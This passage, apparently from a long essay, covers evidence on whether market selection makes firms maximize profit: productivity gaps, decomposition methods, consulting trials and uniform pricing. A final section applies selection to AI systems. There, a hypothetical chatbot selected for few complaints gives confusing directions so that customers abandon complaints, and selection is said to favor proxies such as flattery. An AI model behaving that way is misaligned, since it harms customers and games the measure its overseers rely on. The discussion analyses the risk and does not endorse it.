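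Some of this spread comes from bad data. Most records give a plant's revenue, not its physical output, so a plant that can charge double because it has no local rival looks twice as productive. Economists also miss differences in the skill of workers and the quality of machines. But revenue can also understate the gaps, because efficient plants tend to charge less. Syverson reports that productivity gaps are wider when measured by physical output than by revenue. The gaps can't be pure noise either, because plants with higher measured productivity are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied.

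A productivity lead fades fairly quickly. On average, a plant keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead, measured in logarithms, from one year to the next. At that rate, half the lead would be gone in one to three years, and a 92 percent lead would shrink to between 5 and 24 percent after five. Random errors in the data make leads look shorter-lived than they are. Still, selection by growth alone can take decades to sort an industry, and few leads seem to last that long. Economists consistently find wide productivity gaps, so new gaps must keep replacing old ones.

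A firm with low productivity may still be maximizing profit if its owner is making the most of a badly placed plant and old machines. But the productivity gaps do show that competition leaves much worse producers in business alongside much better ones, partly because many of them hardly compete with each other. Syverson (2004) gives the example of ice factories. Their product is nearly identical everywhere, but it is costly to transport, so an inefficient plant loses little business to an efficient one far away.

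Wide productivity gaps may even be a sign of healthy competition. If many new firms try out different methods, some will do badly for a while. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) found that in American manufacturing, especially in high-tech industries, a rise in the number of new firms goes with wider gaps and slower productivity growth, as one would expect if the new firms were experimenting. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues) lists other possible causes in retailing, including market structure, technology and obstacles to moving resources between firms. Productivity data from a single point in time can't separate these causes, so economists also look at how an industry changes.

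### Splitting up productivity growth

An industry can become more productive without selection if every firm improves. Suppose an industry has three mills, and over ten years one closes and a new one opens.

| Mill | Share of hours, before | Share of hours, after | Cloth per hour, before | Cloth per hour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 12 | 14 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| C (closes) | 20% | – | 6 | – |
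| D (opens) | – | 20% | – | 12 |
| Industry | 100% | 100% | 10 | 12.4 |

Let s be a mill's share, p its productivity and P the industry's, all at the start, and let a prime mark the values at the end. The industry's gain is then

ΔP = Σ sΔp + Σ (p − P)Δs + Σ ΔpΔs + Σ s′(p′ − P) − Σ s(p − P)

The first three sums cover the mills that survive, the fourth covers new mills and the last covers mills that close. Mill A's improvement adds 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Mill A was also 2 above the average and gained ten points of share, which adds 0.2. The third sum, the cross term, adds another 0.2 because A improved and grew at the same time. Mill D adds 0.4 by opening, and C adds 0.8 by closing. The total is 2.4.

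The cross term belongs neither to improvement nor to selection, but economists can remove it by using the average of each mill's starting and final values. In the example, improvement within mills then contributes 0.9, shifts between survivors contribute 0.3, and entry and exit together still contribute 1.2.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied both methods to data from 1977 to 1987 on American manufacturing plants. TFP in the average industry grew by about 10 percent over that decade.

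| Measure and method | Improvement within plants | Shifts between survivors | Cross term | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, starting values | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| TFP, averages | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per worker, starting values | 74% | 8% | −11% | 29% |
| Output per worker, averages | 69% | 1% | – | 30% |

Entry and exit account for 25 to 30 percent of growth by every method. The contribution of shifts between surviving plants depends heavily on the method, partly because of errors in the data. If a plant overstates its workforce in one year, its share of workers looks too large and its output per worker too low, which pushes the cross term down. If it overstates its output, its share of output and its productivity both look too high, which pushes the cross term up. Using averages reduces both distortions.

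The same study also compares plants within a single year. In 1987, industries had about 15 percent more output per hour than they would have had if each plant's share of the work had been unrelated to its productivity, up from about 11 percent in 1977. More productive plants therefore tended to be bigger, and this tendency grew somewhat stronger over the decade.

### Why one study finds strong selection and another finds it weak

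*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found much less support for selection. The study followed about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 2000 or 2001 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts of employment between firms accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. Improvement within firms accounted for the rest. Selection was no stronger in the United States and Britain, the two countries with a reputation for freer markets.

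These figures are closer to those of Foster and colleagues than they look. When both studies measure output per worker, weighted by employment and calculated with averages, shifts between survivors accounted for 1 percent of growth in Foster and colleagues' plants, which is within the range that Dosi and colleagues found. The strong reallocation in the American study comes from plants opening and closing, which Dosi and colleagues could not measure because a firm missing from their data might have closed or just not filed its accounts.

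The length of time studied also matters. Plants that close within a year have about 2 percent of American manufacturing employment at the start of that year, but plants that close within ten years have 28 percent at the start of the decade. Dosi and colleagues added up year-to-year changes, and they studied firms instead of plants. If a firm closes a bad factory and opens a good one, that is exit and entry in a study of plants, but improvement within a firm in a study of firms.

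Even so, a quarter or more probably overstates what selection did through entry and exit. The method compares new plants at the end of a period with closed plants at the beginning, so it also counts general progress. Between 1987 and 1992, for example, new plants were about 7 percent more productive than the ones that had closed, but the average industry's productivity had risen by 3.3 percent. In the mill example, D is more productive than the old industry average of 10 but slightly less productive than the two survivors, which by then average 12.5. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* argues that the usual methods mismeasure entry and exit for similar reasons. In Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, the error was as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth, and shifts between surviving firms mattered much more than other methods had suggested.

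Employment shares can also hide success. In 1980 the average American steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 employees, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. Many mills had become more productive by shrinking, so they look unsuccessful when measured by employment.

### Does higher productivity make a firm grow?

To avoid this problem, Dosi and colleagues also tested whether more productive firms increased their *sales* faster. In the median industry, productivity accounted for between 14 and 19 percent of the differences in sales growth, depending on the country. Lasting differences between firms that were unrelated to measured productivity accounted for a larger share.

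The timing is harder to reconcile with selection. A firm grew about 2 percentage points faster if it was 10 percent more productive this year, but about 2 points slower if it had been 10 percent more productive last year. These effects cancel for a firm that is always 10 percent ahead of its rivals, so a firm that pulls ahead and stays ahead gets one year of faster growth and then grows like everyone else. But in the replicator equation, a type with a lasting advantage keeps gaining share.

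Even the one good year may partly reflect how Dosi and colleagues measured productivity. If customers suddenly buy more and the firm doesn't hire at once, its sales and its output per worker rise together, even though higher productivity didn't cause the growth in sales. They tested whether growth raised later productivity and found little sign that it did, but they expected any remaining bias to make selection look stronger than it is.

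Dosi and colleagues explain their findings by arguing that an industry contains many separate markets. Fiat's small cars don't compete with Ferrari's cars, so comparing the two companies' productivity does little to predict which will grow. An improvement at Fiat may win customers from other makers of small cars, which would explain why growth depends on changes in a firm's productivity rather than its level. This defense of selection is plausible, but testing it would require data on individual products. Dosi and colleagues also allow that many firms may be satisficing, as Winter's bakeries did, rather than trying to grow.

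An earlier study of Italian and French firms, *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), found that more efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but that neither productivity nor profit had much to do with how fast a firm grew. Friedman's argument depends on a link between profit and growth, because he assumed that a firm which behaves like a maximizer will "acquire resources with which to expand". The more efficient firms did acquire the resources, but many evidently didn't use them to expand.

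Newer work suggests that the link may even reverse at the top. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used Canadian tax records and found that firms with higher labor productivity add buildings and equipment faster, but only up to a point, after which growth slows. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* finds a similar bend in the relation between productivity and size. TFP rises with a firm's revenue up to the 90th percentile, levels off, and then falls sharply among the largest firms. Those firms stand out because their methods still work well on a huge scale. Differences in how well methods scale explain about two-thirds of the spread in firm size within industries, and differences in TFP explain the remaining third. A market that rewards scalable methods still selects among firms, but it doesn't select for efficiency at a given size.

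### Do recessions sharpen selection?

In a boom, even a wasteful firm may cover its costs. A slump should make that harder, and if so, most selection may happen in a few bad years. Foster and colleagues found that reallocation accounts for a larger share of productivity growth in downturns. The table combines shifts between surviving firms with the effects of entry and exit, using total factor productivity (TFP) and the method of averages. The last column is the product of the first two.

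| Period | Growth in TFP | Share from reallocation | Percentage points from reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 (deep slump at the end) | 2.7% | 51% | 1.4 |
| 1982–87 (recovery) | 7.3% | 22% | 1.6 |
| 1987–92 (weak economy at the end) | 3.3% | 51% | 1.7 |

The last column shows that reallocation contributed about as much in the recovery as in the two weaker periods. Its share was higher in the weaker periods because improvement within plants was much slower, adding 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points against 5.7 in the recovery. Some of that difference may not be real, since a plant that keeps idle machines and workers through a slump looks less productive than it is. Five-year periods also mix good years with bad ones, so they could hide a short burst of selection. But these figures don't show that recessions make selection stronger.

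A severe recession can even reverse selection. Klein's (2007) blog post *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* describes a study by Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota of Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998. During the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997, efficient firms closed while inefficient ones survived. This happened mainly among new firms, and it contributed substantially to a fall in Japan's productivity.

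Okada and Horioka read the same evidence differently. They argued that selection was still working, but that the strange lending practices of Japanese banks had changed what it favored, so that the most and the least efficient firms survived and those in between did not. Either way, lenders decided which firms stayed open. Relying on outside investors to make selection stricter is therefore risky, since a bank may have its own reasons to keep a bad borrower in business.

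Klein also accepted a reader's comment on his post that an efficient firm may close because its buildings and staff are worth more in another business. Counting closures can therefore make a sensible move look like a failure.

### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Statistics on growth and survival can't show whether a particular firm could have made more money. To find out, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, changed how some large Indian textile firms were run by offering them free advice from management consultants. They chose at random which plants would get the full program. The study covered 17 firms and ran from 2008 to 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action.

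The consultants recommended ordinary practices, such as recording defects, tracking inventory and holding daily meetings about quality. The comparison plants received only a diagnosis of their problems, and they typically didn't adopt the more complex practices on their own.

Productivity rose 17 percent in the first year in the plants that got help applying the advice. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, reports that defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose 9 percent. Annual profit rose by about $325,000. At market rates the advice would have cost around $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

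Friedman's defenders often reply to evidence of inefficiency by pointing to the cost of change. A profit-maximizing mill may keep its old looms because replacing them would cost too much, even if its measured productivity lags behind that of other mills. This may explain many of the productivity gaps between plants, but not those at the Indian mills, where one year's gain from the advice exceeded its full price.

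According to Bloom and colleagues, the owners lacked information and were not lazy. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a network of economists who run such experiments, reports that owners had often never heard of the less common practices. They knew about simple ones, such as measuring defects, but didn't believe these would raise profits. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative. If it is right, the owners may have been maximizing profit as they understood it, but Friedman claimed that firms behave as if they had full information.

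Bloom and colleagues suggest that better-run competitors hadn't driven these mills out because a well-run firm could expand only as far as its managers' time allowed. Within three years, the firms that had received help in the experiment opened more plants, which gives some support to the idea that good management leads to growth. So profit did lead to expansion here once the better practices were in place, but nobody had introduced them, and there wasn't enough pressure to close the firms that did without them.

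Seventeen firms in one industry are a small sample, and a gain of 17 percent is modest beside productivity gaps of five to one. But poor management is not limited to India. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found that differences in management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as differences in research and development. Plants facing more competition tended to be better managed. Yet 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Those plants have the same owners and investors, so a firm that does well overall can keep badly run plants open for a long time.

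### One price in every store

*Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, by Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, shows that most American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though customers in some stores are much more sensitive to price than customers in others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit compared with setting the best price in each store. Unlike the Indian mills, which had to learn something new, these chains already have detailed records of what their customers buy and can change a price by printing a label, so they should be among the firms most likely to maximize profit.

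To see what kind of mistake this is, suppose the owner of the table workshop opens a second shop in a poorer town, where the same number of tables would sell for £20 less each than in the first town. Wood and labor still cost £30 a table.

| Pricing | Richer town | Poorer town | Weekly profit before rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best price in each town | £70, 4 tables | £60, 3 tables | £250 |
| Best single price | £65, 4.5 tables | £65, 2.5 tables | £245 |

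Charging one price costs the owner only 2 percent of profit, because profit changes slowly near the best price. A rival who set the best price in each town would gain on her very slowly. Yet customers in the poorer town pay £5, or about 8 percent, more than the best price there. So weak selection can leave prices further than profits from textbook predictions. The real chains' losses seem to be larger than hers. In an earlier draft, Della Vigna and Gentzkow (2017) estimated an average loss of 7 percent of profit and found that uniform pricing raises the prices poorer households pay relative to richer ones.

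A chain may charge a single price because it makes advertising easier, helps rivals keep prices high without an agreement, or keeps customers from feeling cheated. Any of these could mean that the chain is maximizing profit and that the estimated $16 million loss isn't real. DellaVigna and Gentzkow considered all three in the draft but found the most support for a fourth explanation, the fixed cost to managers of working out separate prices. People in the industry often mentioned inertia and worries about the brand's image. Since $16 million would pay for many analysts, the cost of working out prices can't fully explain why a chain of that size charges a single price, if the estimate is right.

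Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, also find that the extent of uniform pricing varies from product to product, even within one category of food. They add that poorer cities have fewer chains and less product variety, so their residents can face a higher cost of living even where a chain charges everyone the same.

The result most favorable to Friedman is that average prices differ between chains broadly as profit maximization predicts, with chains charging more when their customers are less sensitive to price. An economist who assumed maximization would be about right on which chains are expensive, but wrong about the price in a particular store. The error would matter most after a local shock. If a town's largest employer closed, the theory would predict lower prices in the town's supermarket, but a chain with hundreds of other stores would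 probably leave prices there almost unchanged.

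## What is selected: the firm, its routines or the people in it?

A company's survival depends on its total profit, so stores that set the wrong prices and badly run plants can last for years inside it. Anyone making the selection argument must therefore specify the unit of selection, the thing whose success determines what lasts and spreads. Suppose a mill weaves cloth very cheaply but pays too much for its yarn. If it still earns more than its rivals, it will grow and buy more overpriced yarn. An economist who saw this way of buying yarn spread might wrongly conclude that it was profitable.

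### Firms as carriers of routines

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, which leaves open what corresponds to the animal that carries them. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue in *The Firm as an Interactor* that the firm does. In their account, routines are replicators, which pass on their structure to copies as genes do, and the firm is an interactor, which meets its environment as a single whole. The firm's success or failure therefore determines which routines become more common.

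For a routine to count as a replicator, the original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original, the information that makes them similar must come from the original, and one routine must become two. A bakery's routines meet all four requirements when it sends experienced staff to open a second shop, or when a rival hires those staff away.

Copying is less reliable for routines than for genes. A rival that copies a 20-step routine and has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right has a 36 percent chance of getting the whole routine right. Some errors are useful, as Alchian noted, but if there are too many, a good routine is lost before it can spread. Hodgson and Knudsen suspect that organizations imitate each other less well than people do, because people have had millions of years to evolve the ability.

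They then give four conditions that an interactor must meet. Let p(i, j) be the probability that i comes to an end if j does, and let ε be a small number. For a firm w, the conditions are:

1. If the firm ends, each of its routines r almost certainly ends too, so p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε.
2. The routines are parts of the firm and deal with the outside world through it.
3. The firm and any outside replicator or interactor x can survive without each other, so p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε.
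4. The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can expect in a given environment.

Under these conditions, the skills of individual workers don't count as replicators of the firm. If a mill goes bankrupt, its weavers keep their skills, but the routine that depended on each weaver responding to the others ends. Most teams also fail the conditions for being interactors. A repair crew has its own routines, but it usually breaks up when the mill closes, so it isn't independent of the mill. A band of hunters that lived on what it caught would have qualified as an interactor.

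Takeovers make the test harder to apply, because part of a company can continue inside its buyer. Hodgson and Knudsen favor treating a takeover as survival, and say that a firm ends when it loses all its structure, as in a bankruptcy. But they also cite research suggesting that acquired teams and routines seldom survive intact.

The requirement of independence looks too strict. Suppose a workshop sells all its car seats to one carmaker and would close if the carmaker did. By this test the workshop isn't an interactor, although it can still go bankrupt through its own mistakes. The carmaker isn't one either, because its closure would also close the workshop. Hodgson and Knudsen call their conditions preliminary, and it seems better to treat cohesion as a matter of degree.

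### Do firms have offspring?

Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, accept that routines may be replicators but deny that firms are the right kind of interactor for Darwinian evolution. They argue that successful firms, unlike successful animals, don't have offspring that resemble them, or any offspring at all, so small improvements can't build up over generations.

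Suppose each of 100 bakeries has a one in 100 chance of finding a better way to run its oven, and a separate one in 100 chance of finding a better dough. Each bakery then has a one in 10,000 chance of finding both, so probably none will. If competition only closes the weaker bakeries, each survivor will probably have at most one improvement. But if the others copy a bakery that has found the better way to run its oven, whoever finds the better dough next will have both. Hodgson and Knudsen call simple elimination "subset selection" and the process in which success leads to copies "successor selection".

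Reydon and Scholz were criticizing organizational ecology, a research program that explains the mix of organizations in an industry mainly by which ones open and close. *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism* (Scholz and Reydon, 2013) extends a related criticism to Hodgson's work. If an economist defines bakeries as shops that bake and sell their own bread, a bakery that switches to supplying frozen dough drops out of the population, so no change that large can count as evolution within the population. Biologists avoid this problem by defining populations through reproduction instead of shared traits.

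Denise Dollimore, a researcher in organization studies, agreed that organizational ecology had defined its populations badly. In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique* (2013), she argued that the way to fix this was to trace how routines pass from one firm to another. Her later reply, *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2014), gives examples of firms with offspring. Employees leave to start similar companies and take routines with them, as researchers have found among makers of hard disk drives. Franchises such as McDonald's copy a proven formula as exactly as they can. Mergers can combine the routines of two parent firms.

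These examples show that some firms have something like offspring. But for selection to favor profitable routines, profitable firms must have more offspring than unprofitable ones, and Dollimore's examples don't establish that. Employees may leave to start new companies because they dislike what the old one has become. Schwesinger's *Natural and Economic Selection* (2013) cites research that connects such companies to changes in the parent company's culture.

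Much of the dispute is over what counts as Darwinian. Dollimore requires only variation, inheritance and selection in some form, while Reydon and Scholz want something closer to biological reproduction and put the burden of proof on those who claim to have found it. Alchian's argument about wages doesn't require selection to be Darwinian in either sense, because the average bakery can come to use less labor even if no bakery has descendants. But for selection to build up a complicated and nearly optimal way of doing business, some process must preserve each improvement until the next one arrives.

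A different objection is that firms change too much for selection to work. Winter had argued that selection works only if firms' rules last, and Schwesinger doubts that firms change that slowly.

Dollimore answers that learning and selection can work together. A firm that learns something useful can turn it into a routine, which spreads as the firm grows or others copy it. This answer holds if the firm keeps the routine and its advantage long enough, but most productivity leads fade within a few years.

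Schwesinger expects copying and teaching to spread methods faster than selection does. But they may not spread the most profitable methods, because people also copy what suits their habits and prejudices.

### A practice that helps the firm but loses ground inside it

Even if routines last and spread, a routine that is good for a firm may be bad for the people who carry it out. Suppose a company's divisions can lend each other workers at busy times. Each loan costs the lending division £100 in profit and earns the borrowing division £300, so the company gains £200. If the company pays division heads according to their own division's profit, those who borrow but never lend will do best, and other division heads may copy them.

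In 1970 George Price, who worked on the mathematics of natural selection, published an equation that separates the two effects. Let z be the share of a firm's divisions that lend workers, and w the factor by which the firm's number of divisions grows. A bar marks an average across firms. If the firms start out equal in size, the change in the overall share of divisions that lend is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

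Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and lending. Each firm's difference from average growth is multiplied by its difference from average lending, and the results are averaged. The covariance is positive if firms with more lending grow faster. E(wΔz) is the average change in lending within firms, with each firm's change multiplied by its growth.

Suppose there are two firms with 100 divisions each.

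| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share that lend workers | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth factor | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 on average |
| Divisions at the end | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Share that lend workers | 75% | 15% | 47.7% |

Firm A is 0.1 above average in growth and 0.3 above average in lending, and firm B is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.03, and dividing it by 1.1 shows that selection between the firms raises the overall share of lending by about 2.7 percentage points. The share falls by 5 points inside each firm, so the overall share falls by 2.3 points, even though the firm with more lending grew faster.

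Any of the following changes would make the overall share rise instead:

- **A larger gap in growth.** If firm B stays the same size, firm A must grow by a factor of more than 1.4.
- **Smaller losses inside.** At the original growth rates, lending must lose less than 2.7 points in each firm.
- **A sharper difference between the firms.** Suppose every division of firm A lends at the start and no division of firm B does. Firm B then has no lending to lose, and if firm A falls to 95 percent, the overall share rises to 51.8 percent.

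Mixing divisions between firms has the opposite effect. If the two firms swapped a quarter of their divisions at random before growing, 65 percent of one firm's divisions and 35 percent of the other's would lend, and selection between the firms would add only 1.4 points. Hodgson and Knudsen argue more generally that selection can favor behavior that helps the group but harms the individual, but only if the group's members largely share its fate and newcomers and free riders don't undermine the behavior.

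Selection between firms also weakens as one firm comes to dominate. Once firm A has nine-tenths of all divisions, another round of growth at the same rates adds less than one point to its share, even if the gap in lending between the firms is still 60 points. The losses inside firms can continue at full strength. Schwesinger reports a consensus among biologists that selection is usually weaker at higher levels, such as groups, than at lower ones, though group selection can matter in some circumstances.

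The Price equation is an accounting identity, like the earlier division of productivity growth into improvement within mills and shifts between them. It doesn't show why a firm grew. If firm A had grown only because its rent was low, the calculation would be the same.

### Contracts, budgets and takeovers

The company could stop the losses in lending by charging the borrowing division £200 for each loan. The lender and the borrower would then each gain £100, so division heads who cared only about their own bonuses would agree to lend. Much of a firm's internal organization is meant to do something similar. In *Generalized Darwinism From the Bottom Up*, Stoelhorst (2008) complains that evolutionary theories of the firm usually leave out this social side of organizations because they take the existence of firms as given.

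Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed the conflict between managers and shareholders in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a manager who owns all of her company wants a £1,000 carpet for her office. She pays the whole cost. If she sells 60 percent of the shares and stays on as manager, the carpet costs her only £400, so she is more likely to buy it.

People who expect her to do this will pay less for the shares, so she has a reason to accept audits, or a contract that limits her spending, in return for a better price. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the cost of watching the manager, the cost of the guarantees she gives and the loss that remains. Some loss usually remains because preventing all of it would cost more than it saved.

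They also denied that competition between firms would eliminate agency costs. A company can survive with these costs if its rivals have them too, which is consistent with the replicator equation.

Henry Manne suggested another form of discipline in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). Bad management lowers a company's share price, so an outsider can buy control cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the improvement. If a company is worth £100 million under its present managers and would be worth £130 million under better ones, a bidder who pays £115 million and installs better managers gains £15 million, before the costs of the takeover.

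The fear of losing their jobs in a takeover may make managers more careful even if nobody bids for the company. But if a bidder has to pay £15 million above the current value and spend another £5 million on lawyers and reorganization, managers can waste almost £20 million of the company's value before a takeover becomes profitable.

A takeover also shifts selection from firms to managers, since the company can continue after its managers leave. This would be an advantage if the buyer could remove the bad managers and keep the good routines. Hodgson and Knudsen cite research finding that routines seldom survive intact, which suggests that this is difficult. A merger can still improve the use of capital, as it did for the specialist potteries.

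### When a benefit explains a practice

Economists sometimes explain a practice by pointing out that it helps the firm, which philosophers call a functional explanation. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) that a benefit explains a practice only if it causes the practice to continue through some feedback mechanism. In Elster's account, the people involved must not intend or recognize this effect, because otherwise their intentions would explain the practice.

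Market selection could spread a routine through its effect on profit, even if the people who use it have never thought about why it works. Suppose a customary markup of one third makes a workshop more profitable, the profit lets the owner open another shop, and she uses the same markup there. To show that a routine spread this way, an economist needs evidence for each step.

By this standard, Manne and Zywicki give an incomplete explanation when they suggest that seemingly wasteful layers of bureaucracy protect firms from their employees' biases. Even if the bureaucracy has that benefit, the explanation needs evidence that firms with more of it earned more, that they grew or survived as a result, and that they kept it as they grew. Without that evidence, the bureaucracy may exist because senior managers like having large staffs.

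In *Economic Evolution* (1995), the philosopher Jack Vromen examined economists' selection arguments and distinguished selection among firms from adaptive learning, in which people change what they do in response to results. Either process could make a practice survive because of its benefits, but the two work at different speeds and require different evidence. Schwesinger cites Vromen's later work for a detailed discussion of how far routines can play the part of genes.

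Market selection is therefore the right kind of mechanism for a functional explanation, but an economist still has to show that it operated in a particular case. The link between profit and growth is often the weakest, as it was among the French and Italian firms.

Schwesinger describes a similar complaint by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who called Friedman's argument evolutionary but not "evolutionary enough". Biologists explain an animal's behavior by asking what the behavior is good for, how it works, how it develops in the individual and how it arose in the species. In Wilson's view, Friedman had dealt only with what rational behavior is good for.

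Schwesinger goes too far in the other direction by treating differences in size and structure within an industry as a clear sign that selection probably did not produce them. Selection can leave several types of firm in place if they are equally profitable, as with the two kinds of bakery before wages rose.

### When a firm behaves like one agent

Hodgson and Knudsen's conditions help show whether a firm succeeds or fails as a unit, but they don't show that it has a single aim. A company whose managers constantly fight each other can still go bankrupt as a whole, and its routines will end with it. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating the firm as a person with motives of its own. They compared its behavior to a market's, which results from many people's conflicting aims.

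An economist can still treat a firm as one agent if its internal rules lead the people in it to make the choices a single owner would make. This may be true of some decisions and not others. With a charge of £200 for each loan of workers, the company in the example lends whenever its divisions would gain £300, as a single owner would.

Suppose business slows and a borrowed worker adds only £150 to a division's profit. Lending the worker still costs the other division £100, so a single owner of both would keep lending and gain £50 each time. But no division head will pay the £200 charge for a gain of £150, so the lending stops. The company will act like a single owner again only if someone at headquarters notices the problem, has the authority to lower the charge to, say, £125, and has a reason to do so.

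## How has the argument been applied to AI systems?

Developers usually judge AI systems by their results when training them or choosing among them, much as markets select companies by their profit. Some AI researchers have therefore borrowed the economists' argument to ask whether selection by results will produce systems that behave as if they pursued a goal, even if nobody gives them one. They also ask whether competition between companies run by AI could lead to outcomes that no owner wants.

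### Harmful behavior without a harmful aim

*Unconscious Economics*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists three ways incentives change behavior. People may respond to them deliberately, or they may drift without noticing toward whatever has brought rewards. People who already behave in the rewarded way may also gain influence while others lose it. The post suggests that the last two probably matter more than the first, although textbooks cover them much less.

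One of its examples is a website that pays people according to how many views their videos get. Suppose half the audience watches channels whose owners naturally write sensational titles, and these channels grow by 20 percent a year while the others grow by 10 percent. After ten years the sensational channels have about 70 percent of the audience, even if no owner has changed how they write titles.

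Selection could make an AI system without goals cause the same harm as one that pursues them. This matters because one proposal for making AI safe is to build systems that don't pursue goals. Suppose a shop tries out 100 customer-service chatbots and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. The winner happens to give such confusing directions to the complaints form that most customers give up. The chatbot has no goal of suppressing complaints, and nobody at the shop wanted it to suppress them, but the shop now uses it for every customer.

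As this example shows, selection can explain a harmful habit without showing that the system is a single optimizer that would pursue the same objective in new circumstances. If the shop opens a telephone line for complaints, the chatbot will do nothing about it. A system that aimed at fewer complaints would try to keep customers away from the telephone too. The shop could get that behavior by testing another 100 chatbots after the line opened, but the adjustment would then come from the shop's testing, not from the chatbot.

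### What selection leaves open

In *Optimisation*, Raymond Douglas (2026) builds on that post and warns against confusing two reasons why something may be good at achieving an outcome. Its behavior may follow from predictions about what will work, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure computer, or selection may have shaped it, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Many cases, such as dog breeding, involve both.

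According to Douglas, a system that predicts can find new ways to reach its goal, while a selected system tends to do poorly in conditions unlike those that shaped it. Evolution favored people who left many descendants, but people use contraceptives and eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts, because they inherited desires that used to go along with having descendants rather than a desire for descendants itself. An AI selected for high sales might likewise favor something that usually goes along with sales, such as long conversations with customers.

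Selection may not favor a single kind of behavior. Alchian's firms needed only some profit to survive. Similarly, if a developer keeps every AI system that covers its running costs, many different systems may survive. Success also depends on what buyers want. If customers will pay for a chatbot that admits when it is unsure, competition can favor that trait as easily as it favors flattery.

These points weaken the claim that competition must produce systems that maximize one thing, but they don't show that selected systems are safe. Many behaviors correlate with sales, so a company that knows its chatbot was selected for sales still doesn't know which of those behaviors the chatbot has acquired.

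Selection can also produce a system that predicts. One reader of Douglas's post suggested that this happens when conditions vary so much that fixed habits fail. In chess, for example, a beginner can learn to bring out the knights early, but there are far too many positions for anyone to learn a good move for each, so a strong player has to look ahead. Selection for winning at chess would therefore favor players that look ahead. There is much less reason to expect prediction in a market that rarely changes, since a firm with a fixed markup can do well there for years.

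Another reader doubted that the usual method of training AI counts as selection. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. It doesn't remove the worst models from a population. Others replied that gradient descent in effect selects among all the small changes it could make.

The difference affects how much of the economics carries over. Gradient descent is more powerful than market selection in that it can create behavior the model didn't have before, whereas in the replicator equation a type that nobody has tried stays at zero. But gradient descent still moves step by step with little foresight, like Alchian's grasshopper, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best model.

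### What can a theorem say about a system's insides?

Some researchers hope to replace these analogies with proofs. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposed a research program to find out what kinds of agents are favored by natural selection, AI training or the pursuit of profit across a broad class of environments. He wanted to know what form the agents' goals and models of the world would take, and how these would relate to each other and to the physical system that contains them.

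Wentworth counted coherence theorems among the results that researchers already had. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 for each swap to a preferred fruit. Anyone can sell the trader three swaps in a row, collecting £3 and leaving them with the fruit they started with. The theorems show that, under certain assumptions, any strategy that no other strategy beats in every situation is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Maximizing expected utility means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. If selection removes traders who lose money for nothing, the survivors should look like expected utility maximizers.

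As Wentworth acknowledged, the theorems connect the utility function to the real system only through the system's behavior, so "equivalent" here means equivalent in behavior. They don't show that anything inside the system represents a utility or compares alternatives. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* adds that a system which fits the description of a utility maximizer need not pursue a goal in any ordinary sense. The workshop owner who always charges £70 can count as a maximizer if her utility is highest at that price, but calling her one adds no information about her.

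The same writer explained in a comment on Wentworth's post that the theorems become more informative if we add an assumption, for example that the agent values some resource only for what it can buy. Money fits this assumption well. If the workshop owner values money only as a means, then she fails to maximize when she refuses a price change that would earn her more. An AI system may have no resource that it values only as a means.

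Coherence theorems are also weaker for systems made of several parts. Wentworth noted that if a system has internal state, such as a memory of what it already holds, the argument implies only Pareto optimality across several utility functions, rather than a single utility function.

Suppose a company's sales and production departments can each veto any deal.

| | Effect on sales department | Effect on production department |
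|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | +£300 | −£100 |
| Deal 2 | −£100 | +£300 |
| Both deals | +£200 | +£200 |

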